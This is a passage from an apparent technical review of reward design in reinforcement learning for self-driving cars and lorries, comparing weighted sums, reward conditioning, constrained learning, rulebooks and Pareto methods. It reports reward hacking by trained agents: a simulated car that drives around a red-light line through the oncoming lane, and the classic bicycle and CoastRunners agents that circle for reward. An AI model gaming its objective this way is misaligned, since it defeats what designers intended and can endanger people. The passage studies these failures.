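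In Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the two already overlapped at the start. Outside reviewers might have assigned some of the blame differently, but all the collisions together occurred in under half a per cent of scenarios.

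The CARLA result also calls for caution because the policy had practised on similar roads, although it had never driven the test routes. Gigaflow's eight training maps are CARLA maps, which the simulator stretched and mirrored into 128 variants.

### Safe driving under a lenient penalty

Gigaflow's collision penalty is lenient by the standards of the audit of published rewards, even at its strictest setting. Suppose a trip has four waypoints, worth 1 point each, and the car crashes at 10 metres per second after reaching two of them. The collision penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 points, so the trip returns −2, while a completed trip returns 4. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, the break-even crash rate, below which driving returns more than staying parked, is 4/(2 + 4), or about 67 per cent.

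Yet the policy trained under this reward hardly ever crashed. A crash lowers the return by 6 points compared with finishing the trip, and avoiding one usually adds a second or two of driving. That is enough incentive to drive safely if safe driving is possible and training lasts long enough for the policy to learn it. This result supports the designers in the dispute over leniency whose collision penalties looked far too small. The reward also passes the ordering check in this example, since crashing halfway returns less than staying parked.

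Knox and colleagues' objection still applies when safe driving is impossible. If the road were so icy that half of all trips ended in a crash, this reward would favour setting out rather than staying parked.

### Rebuilding the system in Tartu

Sisask et al., at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's method with the aim of eventually running the policy on a real car in their city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 agents at a time in a square 200 metres across. Their reward has these terms, with the weights again drawn separately for each agent:

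- 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint;
- a penalty for hitting another vehicle, with a weight from 0 to 1 that the simulator multiplies by 1 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second;
- a penalty for hitting the edge of the road, with the same range and formula;
- a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light, with a weight from 0 to 1;
- a penalty of up to 0.01 for every step with acceleration above 3 metres per second squared;
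- small rewards and penalties for position in the lane and direction along the road;
- 0.00025 points for every step spent moving forwards at 2.5 metres per second or more.

The researchers trained two networks. One is a *Transformer*, which can compare all the objects around the car with one another. The other, Deep Sets, summarises each group of objects separately and then combines the summaries. For testing, the researchers set every weight to its maximum. The table gives the results on the CARLA leaderboard routes. The infraction factor starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

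| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 |

The two Tartu policies have almost the same driving score but fail in different ways. Deep Sets often doesn't finish the route, while the Transformer completes 84 per cent but breaks more rules. With that completion rate and Gigaflow's infraction factor, the Transformer would have scored roughly 80, so most of its 64-point deficit comes from infractions.

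On these routes, the Transformer collided with other vehicles less often than Gigaflow, at a rate of 0.02 compared with 0.07, although it did slightly worse than Gigaflow on two other sets of CARLA routes. It ran red lights far more often, at a rate of 2.20 compared with 0.01.

### What happened at red lights

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84 per cent of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The policy had learned the training rule, which penalises a car only if some part of it overlaps the line while the light is red. The CARLA test also penalises a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

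The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the car used that lane to avoid the line and drove through on red without a penalty.

No choice of weights would close this loophole, because a higher red-light weight only increases the penalty for crossing the line, and driving around the line carries no penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which changes what the reward measures. They are also puzzled that Gigaflow ran so few red lights, because as far as they can tell its lights and penalty worked similarly.

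### Stop signs, priority and pedestrians

The Tartu reward has no term for stop signs. The city's map marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line, and give-way signs are much more common there, so the researchers did not want the car to stop at every line. CARLA, however, requires a full stop at stop signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when no other vehicle was present or none affected the car. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

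About one in seven violations was therefore dangerous in itself. Most of the others reflect a difference between what the designers wanted and what the test measures, although a human driver could still be fined for them.

A self-play policy can avoid collisions without following the rules of priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter, so there is no sign that the policy used them.

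The car also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped 14 per cent of the time, passed behind the person 71 per cent of the time and cut in front 15 per cent of the time. By contrast, in 128 tests that started in the wrong lane for a turn, the car failed only once to change lanes in time.

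Some of these rules are hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general formula for deciding whether a car has given way at a line. They suggest adding human examples to self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, on the grounds that policies that only maximise reward may act unpredictably and coordinate badly with people.

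### Why the two scores are hard to compare

The gap between 29 and 93 does not measure how well reward conditioning transfers to a new city, because the Tartu networks were also smaller and had less training than Gigaflow. They have about 600,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with Gigaflow's six million. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving experience and Deep Sets on 630 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that size made little difference, but they did not train larger networks for nearly as long as Gigaflow was trained.

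Gigaflow also had an advantage on these maps because it trained on variants of CARLA's towns. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway round a tight bend despite having enough space to continue, and the researchers suspect that Tartu has no bends like these. The gap was much smaller in Waymax, where neither system had trained on the maps. The Transformer scored 96.35 and Gigaflow 99.16, though the scenes last only a few seconds and the Transformer still collided about five times as often as Gigaflow.

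The weights for comfort and lane position also differed. Gigaflow's safety test used mid-range values, while the Tartu tests used the maximum for both. Different weights might have improved the Tartu policies' score, but they could not have made the policies stop at stop signs.

The study does provide direct evidence that conditioning changes behaviour. Toward the end of training, cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions between vehicles. If the weights are independent, only 19 per cent of pairs include such a car. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference, so a car's own caution gives it only limited protection. Cars with a low weight for hitting the road edge also hit it more often, but the weight had no visible effect across the three quarters of its range above 0.25.

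### Traffic the policy has not met

Some of the Tartu car's failures came from relying on others to cooperate. It would pull out to pass a vehicle while another approached, both cars would brake, and neither would move again. In self-play, the other car runs the same policy and may learn to resolve such a standoff, but CARLA's cars do neither.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests this weakness with a benchmark called BehaviorBench. The researchers trained policies by self-play for 100 billion agent steps under two fixed rewards. Both give 1 point for reaching the goal. The simple reward otherwise only subtracts 0.5 for leaving the road and, for a collision, 0.5 plus an amount that depends on speed. The complex reward raises both 0.5 weights to 3 and adds terms for comfort, lane position, direction, speed, reversing and time.

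Those complex weights are almost exactly the ones in Gigaflow's safety test, without the red-light term. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the effect of training only under the setting that Gigaflow's designers selected after training.

The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, one selected for busy traffic and the other drawn at random. The table shows how the policy trained under the simple reward performed in the busy set with different kinds of traffic. A collision counts only if the policy's car was at fault.

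| Other road users | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive setting | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Conditioned policy, normal setting | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Conditioned policy, cautious setting | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Recorded traffic that does not react | 21.2% | 63.7% |

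Collisions occurred in 40 scenes with rule-based drivers, eight times as many as the 5 with copies of the policy. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap. The collision rate with rule-based drivers did not fall steadily over the 100 billion training steps.

The policy did best with traffic that drove the way it did. The aggressive setting has no comfort penalty and hardly any lane penalties, which makes it the closest of the three to the simple reward. Cautious drivers caused more than six times as many collisions as aggressive ones. This fits the explanation that the policy had adapted to its training partners.

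The problem looks worse in the last row than it is, because recorded cars keep to their paths even when a human driver would have braked. A rule-based planner was at fault in only 3.6 per cent of the same scenes, partly because it made very little progress. It reached its goal in just 12.4 per cent of them.

On nuPlan, the policy trained under the simple reward scored 67, while Gigaflow scored 93.8 on the same scenes. Its comfort score was 39 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 96. The simple reward has no comfort term, so training did not optimize for it.

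Comparing the two projects suggests that Gigaflow's robustness comes from the variety of its drivers as well as the reward weights it uses in the end. But the projects also differ in scale, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. At a tenth of a second per step, 100 billion steps is about 320 years of driving, a thirtieth of what Gigaflow had. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also trained a conditioned policy, but used it mainly to control the traffic and left it out of the main comparison of planners.

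### Where the tuning goes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they did not "design delicate reward terms". They argue that if the range of reward weights is wide enough, the best driving style may lie within it. The designer can then find that style after training, for instance by adjusting the inputs until the car drives like an ideal recorded driver.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls the method highly effective but replies that the design effort moves from the reward to the range of weights. Gigaflow's details support this. Its designers limited red lights to 10 seconds in training because agents would have gained by running longer ones. If rewards worth 4 points lie just beyond the light, waiting 10 seconds reduces their present value by about 0.13 points and waiting a minute by about 0.73, given Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. An agent with a red-light weight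 of 0.5 would therefore wait at the short light and run the long one. The researchers found that the trained policy also waits at longer lights, but they had to anticipate the problem and design the training around it.

The researchers also rewarded forward movement because it sped up early learning and helped prevent gridlock, so this reward is a hint in the audit's sense. An automatic search chose some settings of the simulator and the learning algorithm. The researchers then trained many policies and watched videos of the remaining crashes, which often exposed errors in the simulator, such as gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide. This was also trial and error, but most of it corrected the simulator rather than the objectives.

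The ranges affect what the policy learns about other drivers. Starting the range of collision weights at 0.25 would remove the most reckless drivers from training, and the final policy might be less prepared for them. But including too many reckless drivers would make the training traffic unlike that of any real town.

Someone must also choose which setting to use, and it may not have the intended effect. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested its conditioned policy under three settings in rule-based traffic. The aggressive setting had the most collisions and reached the most goals, as intended, but the cautious setting had slightly more collisions than the normal one. The researchers attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic. The cautious setting has the same collision weight as the normal one, but it doubles the comfort penalty and shifts the car half a metre from the lane centre, so reluctance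 to brake hard or poor positioning could also have contributed.

A strict setting can also be near the limit of what the policy encountered in training. Gigaflow's safety test sets five reward weights to the top of their ranges. If the weights are drawn independently, only one training agent in 100,000 would have all five in the top tenth. Gigaflow simulated millions of agents at a time, so its policy still gained experience with settings close to the test's, but a smaller project's policy would gain far less.

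Even so, conditioning reduces the training needed to correct mistakes in the weights. Roy and colleagues needed 343 training runs to try every combination of seven values for three penalties. A designer could test the same combinations after training one conditioned policy, if it had learned to drive well under all of them. The designer would still need a way to judge the results, and could adjust only the terms already in the reward.

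## Tests of methods that do not fix one weighted sum

Reward conditioning lets a designer change the weights after training, but the designer still has to express every preference as a weight. With other methods, the designer instead sets a limit on each unwanted behaviour, ranks the objectives by priority, or chooses among trained policies.

### Limits with adjustable penalties

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one reward while keeping other measured costs below stated limits. For example, a designer might ask for as much progress as possible from a car that spends no more than 1 per cent of its time over the lane line. Many algorithms for this combine the reward and the limits in a formula called the Lagrangian:

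L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁ × (C₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂ × (C₂(π) − d₂) − …

J(π) is the policy's average return from the main reward. Each C is the average amount of one cost, and each d is the limit on it. Each λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that can't fall below zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with the multipliers held still, and then it updates each multiplier:

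new λ = old λ + step size × (C − d), or zero if that is negative

In the first step, the agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum, the main reward minus λ times each cost. Unlike with a hand-made reward, the algorithm keeps changing the weights. The table shows how one multiplier changes with a limit of 1 per cent and a step size of 10.

| Round | Time over the line | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
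|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4% | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2% | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5% | −0.05 | 0.75 |

The penalty grows while the car breaks the limit. In round 5 the car is more careful than the designer required, so the penalty shrinks and the car can pursue more progress. If the car would stay within the limit anyway, the multiplier falls to zero and the penalty stops affecting training.

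### Five limits in the arena

When costs are in arbitrary units, it is hard to choose a useful limit, and researchers have sometimes had to train an agent without limits first to learn what range of values to expect. Roy and colleagues avoid this by setting each cost to 1 on steps where a behaviour occurs and 0 on all others. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the designer can set the limit as a percentage.

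They tested the method in the arena where their sweep of 343 weightings had failed. To the three conditions from that sweep they added two limits, which let the agent exceed a set speed on at most 1 per cent of steps and be off the ground on at most 40 per cent. With any one of the five limits, agents learned in three million steps to reach the green tile and keep within the limit. With all five, after ten million steps, the agents kept within the limits but never learned to reach the tile. They settled on a trivial behaviour that they could hardly change without breaking a limit, much like the car that stays parked to avoid collision penalties.

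Part of the cause lies in how Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers. An ordinary multiplier can grow without bound when the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, and very large penalties make learning unstable. They therefore make all the weights add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The algorithm adjusts the z values, a is a fixed number, and the main reward gets the remaining weight. If a is 0 and each of the five z values has risen to 2, each limit has a weight of 0.195 and the main reward has only 0.026. The agent then has almost no incentive to look for the tile until it has satisfied the limits.

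To fix this, they made success another limit, requiring the agent to reach the tile in at least 99 per cent of episodes. An agent that avoids lava by staying still now breaks this limit, which raises the multiplier for success. With this addition, the agents reached the tile and kept within all five limits. The agents learned even faster when the main reward, which also rewards getting closer to the tile, was weighted by the success multiplier whenever that was larger than its own weight. The published curves are averages over five seeds.

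The second task took place on a much larger video-game map with buildings, mountains, tunnels, lava and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. Roy and colleagues set four limits, including that the agent be in lava on no more than 0.1 per cent of steps, and a target of success in 80 per cent of episodes. Training took up to 50 million steps, and the agent completed the task within the limits.

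The method replaced a search over weights with a handful of percentages, which saves a lot of work, but it still needed some tuning. The researchers had to choose how often to update the multipliers and what step size to use, which was 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 on the large map. A designer also still decides which behaviours to count and how much of each to allow. No outside standard determined whether spending 1 per cent of the time in lava was acceptable in the arena, but a fleet operator would have to justify the equivalent number for a car.

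### Limits that conflict, oscillate or hold only on average

Sometimes no policy can meet every limit. To test this case, Roy and colleagues forbade the agent to touch the ground during the first 7.5 million training steps, which was impossible, and then replaced that limit with an achievable one. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept rising, the agent's estimates of future costs diverged, and its performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when the weights added up to 1.

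However, stable training does not determine which limit to relax when two conflict. On an icy day, it may be impossible to keep crashes below their limit and also complete 99 per cent of trips. The multipliers for both limits then keep rising, and the balance between them depends on the update rule rather than on anyone's judgement of which matters more.

A multiplier can also swing back and forth. The three policies from the earlier example have these scores for progress and safety: Stop (0, 10), Careful (4, 5) and Fast (10, 0). If the designer wants as much progress as possible with average safety of at least 5, the Lagrangian gives Stop a total of 5λ, Careful 4, and Fast 10 − 5λ. Fast has the highest total when λ is below 1, and Stop has the highest when λ is above 1. Careful never has the highest total, because for any fixed λ the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, and maximizing a weighted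 sum misses policies in a dent of the Pareto front.

If the agent always switches to the best policy for the current λ, it alternates between Fast and Stop. Fast breaks the limit, so λ rises past 1 and the agent switches to Stop. Stop is safer than the limit requires, so λ falls below 1 and the agent switches back. Averaged over many rounds, safety is 5 and progress is 5, the same as for the coin flip between Stop and Fast. But the designer receives whichever policy was in use when training ended. An agent that changes gradually might settle on the coin flip itself. Roy and colleagues note that constrained problems in general require policies that choose at random.

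Delays in measurement make the swings worse. In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers often, using large samples that included driving by older versions of the policy. The multipliers overshot because they were adjusted for behaviour the agent had already abandoned. For the arena, the researchers settled on one update every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps.

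Those samples also show that an agent can meet a limit on an average in very different ways. It can meet a 1 per cent limit on time in lava by touching lava briefly in every episode, or by spending one episode in a hundred entirely in lava. A similar limit on rough driving could give a passenger many slightly rough trips or one terrible trip.

Rare events also make the multiplier erratic. If a designer allows a crash on one step in 100,000 and the algorithm measures 2,000 steps at a time, a policy exactly at the limit has no crash in 98 per cent of samples. Its multiplier therefore drifts downwards most of the time and jumps after a crash. Larger samples would smooth this out, but a sample would need a million steps to contain ten crashes on average.

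### Rulebooks and ties

A designer who can't say how much of each fault to allow may still be able to say which fault is worse. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to write down such judgements, and the company nuTonomy used this method on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. Censi and colleagues also identified which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, so a designer could, for example, add rules for local driving customs without undoing earlier ones.

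Suppose a rulebook ranks collisions first, crossing a solid line second and delay third. A delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can either cross the line for two seconds or wait ten minutes. Neither choice causes a collision, so the car follows the second rule and waits. The designer does not have to specify how many minutes of delay equal one line crossing, but under strict priority the car would wait even if the delay were ten hours.

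Strict priority causes more problems with a trained agent, because the agent only estimates how safe each action is. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the top objective decides nearly everything, often because of noise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may then give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and may even stay still. It proposes treating actions as tied on an objective when they are nearly equally good, and letting the next objective decide.

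Their agent also estimates more than an average. It uses *distributional* reinforcement learning, which predicts the range of returns an action may bring, from bad luck to good. The comparison under one objective works like this:

1. The agent rescales the predicted returns, so that objectives with large numbers and small numbers become comparable.
2. At each level of luck, it notes the best return that any action offers. Together these form an ideal profile, which no single action may match.
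3. It scores each action by its average distance from that profile.
4. If two actions' distances differ by no more than a set tolerance, they tie. Otherwise the closer one wins.

Suppose a car at a junction can wait, pull out into a wide gap or pull out into a narrow one, and has these rescaled predictions for safety:

| Action | Bad luck | Typical | Good luck | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
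| Wait | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Wide gap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Narrow gap | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.70 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, taking the narrow gap ranks below both other actions on safety and is eliminated. Waiting and taking the wide gap tie on safety, so the choice between them depends on lower-priority objectives, and taking the wide gap will probably score better on progress. With a tolerance of zero, the car waits.

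### Safety first at junctions without traffic lights

The agent in the experiment ranked safety (no collisions or road departures) first, followed by low risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. In CARLA, it drove through junctions without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. The main baseline learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives, with weights from the 2025 reward described earlier. A second baseline used the same weighted sum in a network with as many outputs as objectives, to check whether extra capacity explained any gain. A third estimated each objective separately and averaged the estimates.

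The table gives the percentage of trips at unfamiliar junctions that succeeded and the percentage that ended in a collision. Each figure is the average of three seeds with three test runs each.

| Agent | Half traffic: success | Half traffic: collision | Full traffic: success | Full traffic: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 | 24.8 | 43.4 | 53.8 |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4 | 27.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
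| Separate estimates, averaged | 59.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 60.4 |
| Priorities, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| Priorities, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 | 17.5 | 63.7 | 35.3 |

With the tighter tolerance, the priority agent beat the weighted sum by 8 points in half traffic and 20 in full traffic. Its results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4 points in full traffic compared with 18 for the weighted sum. With the looser tolerance, the priority agent lost most of its advantage in full traffic, and the larger weighted-sum network did better.

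The rule for comparing actions mattered as much as the order of priorities. When Abouelazm and colleagues kept the same priorities and a tolerance of 0.4 but compared actions by their average return in the worst cases, success in full traffic fell to 22 per cent, half that of the weighted sum. Leaving part of the order unspecified had little effect. An agent that did not rank risk against lane keeping succeeded on 64 per cent of trips in full traffic, about the same as the agent with a complete order.

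Putting safety first did not make this car too cautious. In full traffic, 99.7 per cent of the best agent's trips ended in success, a collision or a road departure, so it can hardly ever have sat at a junction until time ran out. A version that used the priorities to choose actions but not during training was a little cautious. It had slightly fewer collisions, but about 4 per cent of its trips in full traffic ended in none of these three ways, presumably because the car was stuck or too slow.

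A tolerance of 0.2 was therefore loose enough to keep this car moving, while 0.4 was loose enough to make it less safe. The experiment didn't include a tolerance of zero, so the risk that strict priority would keep the car stationary remains theoretical. Although its designers ranked avoiding collisions above everything else, the best agent still crashed on more than a third of its trips in full traffic.

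A person now has to choose the tolerance, which is hard to set. The agent rescales its predictions by their own spread, so a tolerance of 0.2 does not correspond to any fixed chance of a crash. The tolerance also applies separately to each decision, so a car that accepts a slightly less safe action than the safest one twice a second could accumulate more risk over a whole trip than anyone would have approved.

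Ties can also make a choice depend on an action the car doesn't take, which never happens with a weighted sum. Suppose three actions lie 0, 0.15 and 0.3 from the ideal on safety, and the less safe ones make more progress. With a tolerance of 0.2, the third action is eliminated because it is too far behind the first on safety. The car picks the second, which ties with the first on safety and makes more progress. If the first action were unavailable, the second and third would tie on safety, and the car would pick the third.

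### Many trade-offs first, a choice afterwards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can produce a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front, so that a designer can see what is possible before choosing one. Earlier methods often stored each policy separately. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead extended PPO to train one network that takes the objectives' weights as an input, an idea Gigaflow used for driving. In a small game where bigger treasures require more fuel, their networks covered the true front well, apart from a few outliers when one objective had a weight near zero.

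Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, applied a similar network to a simulated 44-tonne lorry. Rather than drawing the training weights at random, their method looks for weights at which a better policy might exist:

1. Train a policy with all the weight on the first objective, and record its separate returns.
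2. Find the weights at which the best known policy changes from one to another.
3. Estimate how much a new policy could improve on the known ones at each of these weights.
4. Train at the weights with the largest estimated improvement, while also practising some of the earlier ones, and repeat.

Step 2 can find a policy that the designer's choice of weights missed. The version of Careful that scored 6.1 for safety was best only in a narrow range of weights, which trials at 0.49 and 0.51 missed. Those trials found only Stop and Fast, and the better of the two changes from Stop to Fast at 0.5. This method would therefore test 0.5 next and find that version of Careful. It would never find the original Careful, which is not best at any weight.

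### The lorry's costs

The lorry travels three kilometres along a three-lane motorway. About once a second, the agent changes its desired speed, chooses a gap to the vehicle ahead or starts a lane change. Pathare and colleagues express all three objectives in euros. The safety objective adds 4.41 for arriving and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. The other two objectives are the cost of the driver, at 50 an hour, and the cost of electricity, at 0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

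After a million training steps, they tested 500 weight settings on five trips each. They discarded every policy that had a collision and kept those that no other policy beat on both energy cost and driver cost. The table gives some of the remaining policies.

| Traffic and policy | Speed (m/s) | Energy (€) | Driver (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: slowest that always arrived | 19.0 | 1.63 | 2.20 | 3.83 |
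| None: cheapest that always arrived | 20.7 | 1.72 | 2.02 | 3.74 |
| None: fastest | 23.0 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 4.15 |
| Heavy: slowest that always arrived | 18.4 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 3.80 |
| Heavy: fastest | 20.5 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 3.79 |
| None: barely moved | 1.6 | 0.16 | 2.79 | 2.95 |

On an empty road, the optimal speed can be calculated with a formula. It is a constant 24 metres per second, which costs 3.68 euros, and the cheapest learned policy came within 6 cents of that. Driving experiments seldom allow this useful check, which compares learned policies with a known optimum instead of with each other.

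The empty road also suits weighted sums because, at a constant speed, the driver's cost falls smoothly as the energy cost rises, and the Pareto front is convex. Both costs are in euros, so changing a weight is the same as changing a price. By the study's formula, doubling the price of electricity would lower the best speed from 24 to about 19 metres per second. A haulier could therefore use one trained network in countries with different wages and energy prices.

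The lorry in the last row of the table barely moved, like the parked car. It covered about 340 metres before time ran out, and this result is on the front because no other used so little energy. Some weights favour it. If energy has a weight of 0.8 and the other two objectives have 0.1 each, barely moving saves 1.25 weighted euros of energy compared with the cheapest successful trip and loses only 0.52 in revenue and wages. Discounting adds to the problem because, with a discount factor of 0.98 per decision, the 4.41 euros for arriving are worth only about 25 cents at departure.

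Such policies were common on the published fronts. In heavy traffic, only 5 of the 17 policies completed all five trips, and 3 completed none. The collision check is also lenient, because a lorry that crashes on one trip in ten still has a 59 per cent chance of making five trips without a crash.

The network produced better policies than an earlier method based on deep Q-networks when each was given half a million steps. But choosing from a list of tested policies worked better than giving the network the weights and letting it drive. Across 50 sets of weights, Pathare and colleagues found an average weighted return of 0.34 with the best known policy for each set, compared with −0.30 with the network.

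### Someone still has to choose a point

A front narrows the options but doesn't pick one. In the lorry's case, prices make the policy with the lowest total cost the obvious choice. Other policies on the front can be poor choices. On the empty road, one policy spent 8 cents more on energy than its neighbour on the front to save 1 cent in wages, which no haulier would want at the study's prices.

Prices also make earlier choices easy to miss. The 1,000 euros charged for a collision covers only the share of an insurance claim that the lorry's owner pays, and leaves out the harm to other people. A successful trip earns a profit of about 0.67 euros, so by this accounting the lorry breaks even if it crashes once in about 1,500 trips, or every 4,500 kilometres. Human drivers crash far less often than that.

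The study leaves the choice about costs for later, but safety depends partly on a fixed, hand-written rule that stops the lorry from changing lanes when the gaps are too small. Without the rule, fewer collision-free policies reached the front.

A method that does not combine its objectives into one weighted sum can still use weights within an objective. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) builds a Pareto front from recordings of real automated vehicles in Washington, D.C., scoring each moment for safety, efficiency and interaction. The efficiency score is the average of one measure for the gap to the vehicle ahead and another for how strongly the vehicle behind has to react. This average weights the two measures equally, and different weights would have changed which moments made the front.

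They found that 43 moments, or 0.23 per cent, were Pareto-optimal, and took this as a sign that vehicles rarely do well on all three objectives at once. The small share may be a poor measure of how well the vehicles were driven. A car on an open road can score better on every objective than a car in a queue, however well the car in the queue is driven, and among thousands of moments only a few can be unbeaten.

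In *EvaDrive*, Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe their planner as free of weighted sums. In each round, it proposes paths, keeps those that no other path beats, and uses a random selection of them to guide the next round. However, they adjust the weights on the objectives to make the car drive in a particular style.

### What people can state reliably

The three policies from the earlier example show how much the form of an instruction matters. The table gives three instructions that a person might think express the same moderate preference.

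| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep average safety at 5 or more, then maximise progress | The coin flip between Stop and Fast, or Careful if the policy can't be random |
| Put safety first, but treat differences of up to 5 as ties | Careful |
| Show the options first | Only Stop and Fast, if a weighted sum generates the options |

None of the main experiments tested which kind of instruction people give most reliably. Roy and colleagues set their own limits, Abouelazm and colleagues chose the order, and Pathare and colleagues set the prices and left the final choice open. The results show how well an algorithm carries out an instruction, but they don't show whether a passenger, engineer or regulator would have given the right one.

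The studies of designers provide only indirect evidence. Practitioners did badly when they had to invent reward numbers, and much better when they could compare two candidate rewards with the help of a ranking of trips. This suggests that people will find it easier to choose between finished policies than to write limits or tolerances, at least for qualities they can see, such as hesitation at junctions. For rare harm, a stated limit probably works better, especially where law or insurance already supplies a number, because a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips and one that crashes once in 100,000 will look identical in a hundred test drives. Most people could probably agree on the top of a priority order, with avoiding collisions above comfort, but few would have an opinion about a tolerance of 0.2.

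In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who can't say whether a faster drive or a safer one is better. Systems that learn from comparisons usually discard such answers. Drago and colleagues let the expert label the pair "incomparable" and treat the label as information about which objectives conflict.

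Drago and colleagues' model gives each possible answer a score that depends on how the two drives differ. With one plausible choice of settings, if one drive is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety, the modelled expert calls the pair incomparable 94 per cent of the time. If the drive is 3 points better on both, the expert prefers it 84 per cent of the time. Learning from such answers is harder because, as Drago and colleagues prove, no model with the properties they want gives a bowl-shaped error to minimise when there are several objectives. An answer of "incomparable" also leaves the car without an instruction, so somebody still has to supply a limit, an order of priority or a choice.

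Researchers could test these methods directly and fairly cheaply. They could ask the same people to set limits, to rank the objectives with tolerances, and to choose from a set of trained policies, then repeat the questions a few weeks later. After training a car on each answer, they could measure how often people contradicted themselves and which of the cars those people preferred to ride in.

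## The same failures in games, traffic control and language models

Agents circled for reward long before researchers trained them to drive in simulated traffic. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. If each lap took it 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back, at 1 point per metre, ten laps would earn 300 points, while riding straight to a goal 200 metres away would earn 200. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the 30 points on the second half of each lap.

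OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress, but the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

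Finishing the course normally could not have earned as much as circling, so the fault was in the reward, not the training. DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI suggests that very little human feedback might have prevented the circling.

### Racing hard without being thrown out

A carefully tuned weighted sum can succeed. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race in a realistic PlayStation game. In October 2021, four GT Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52.

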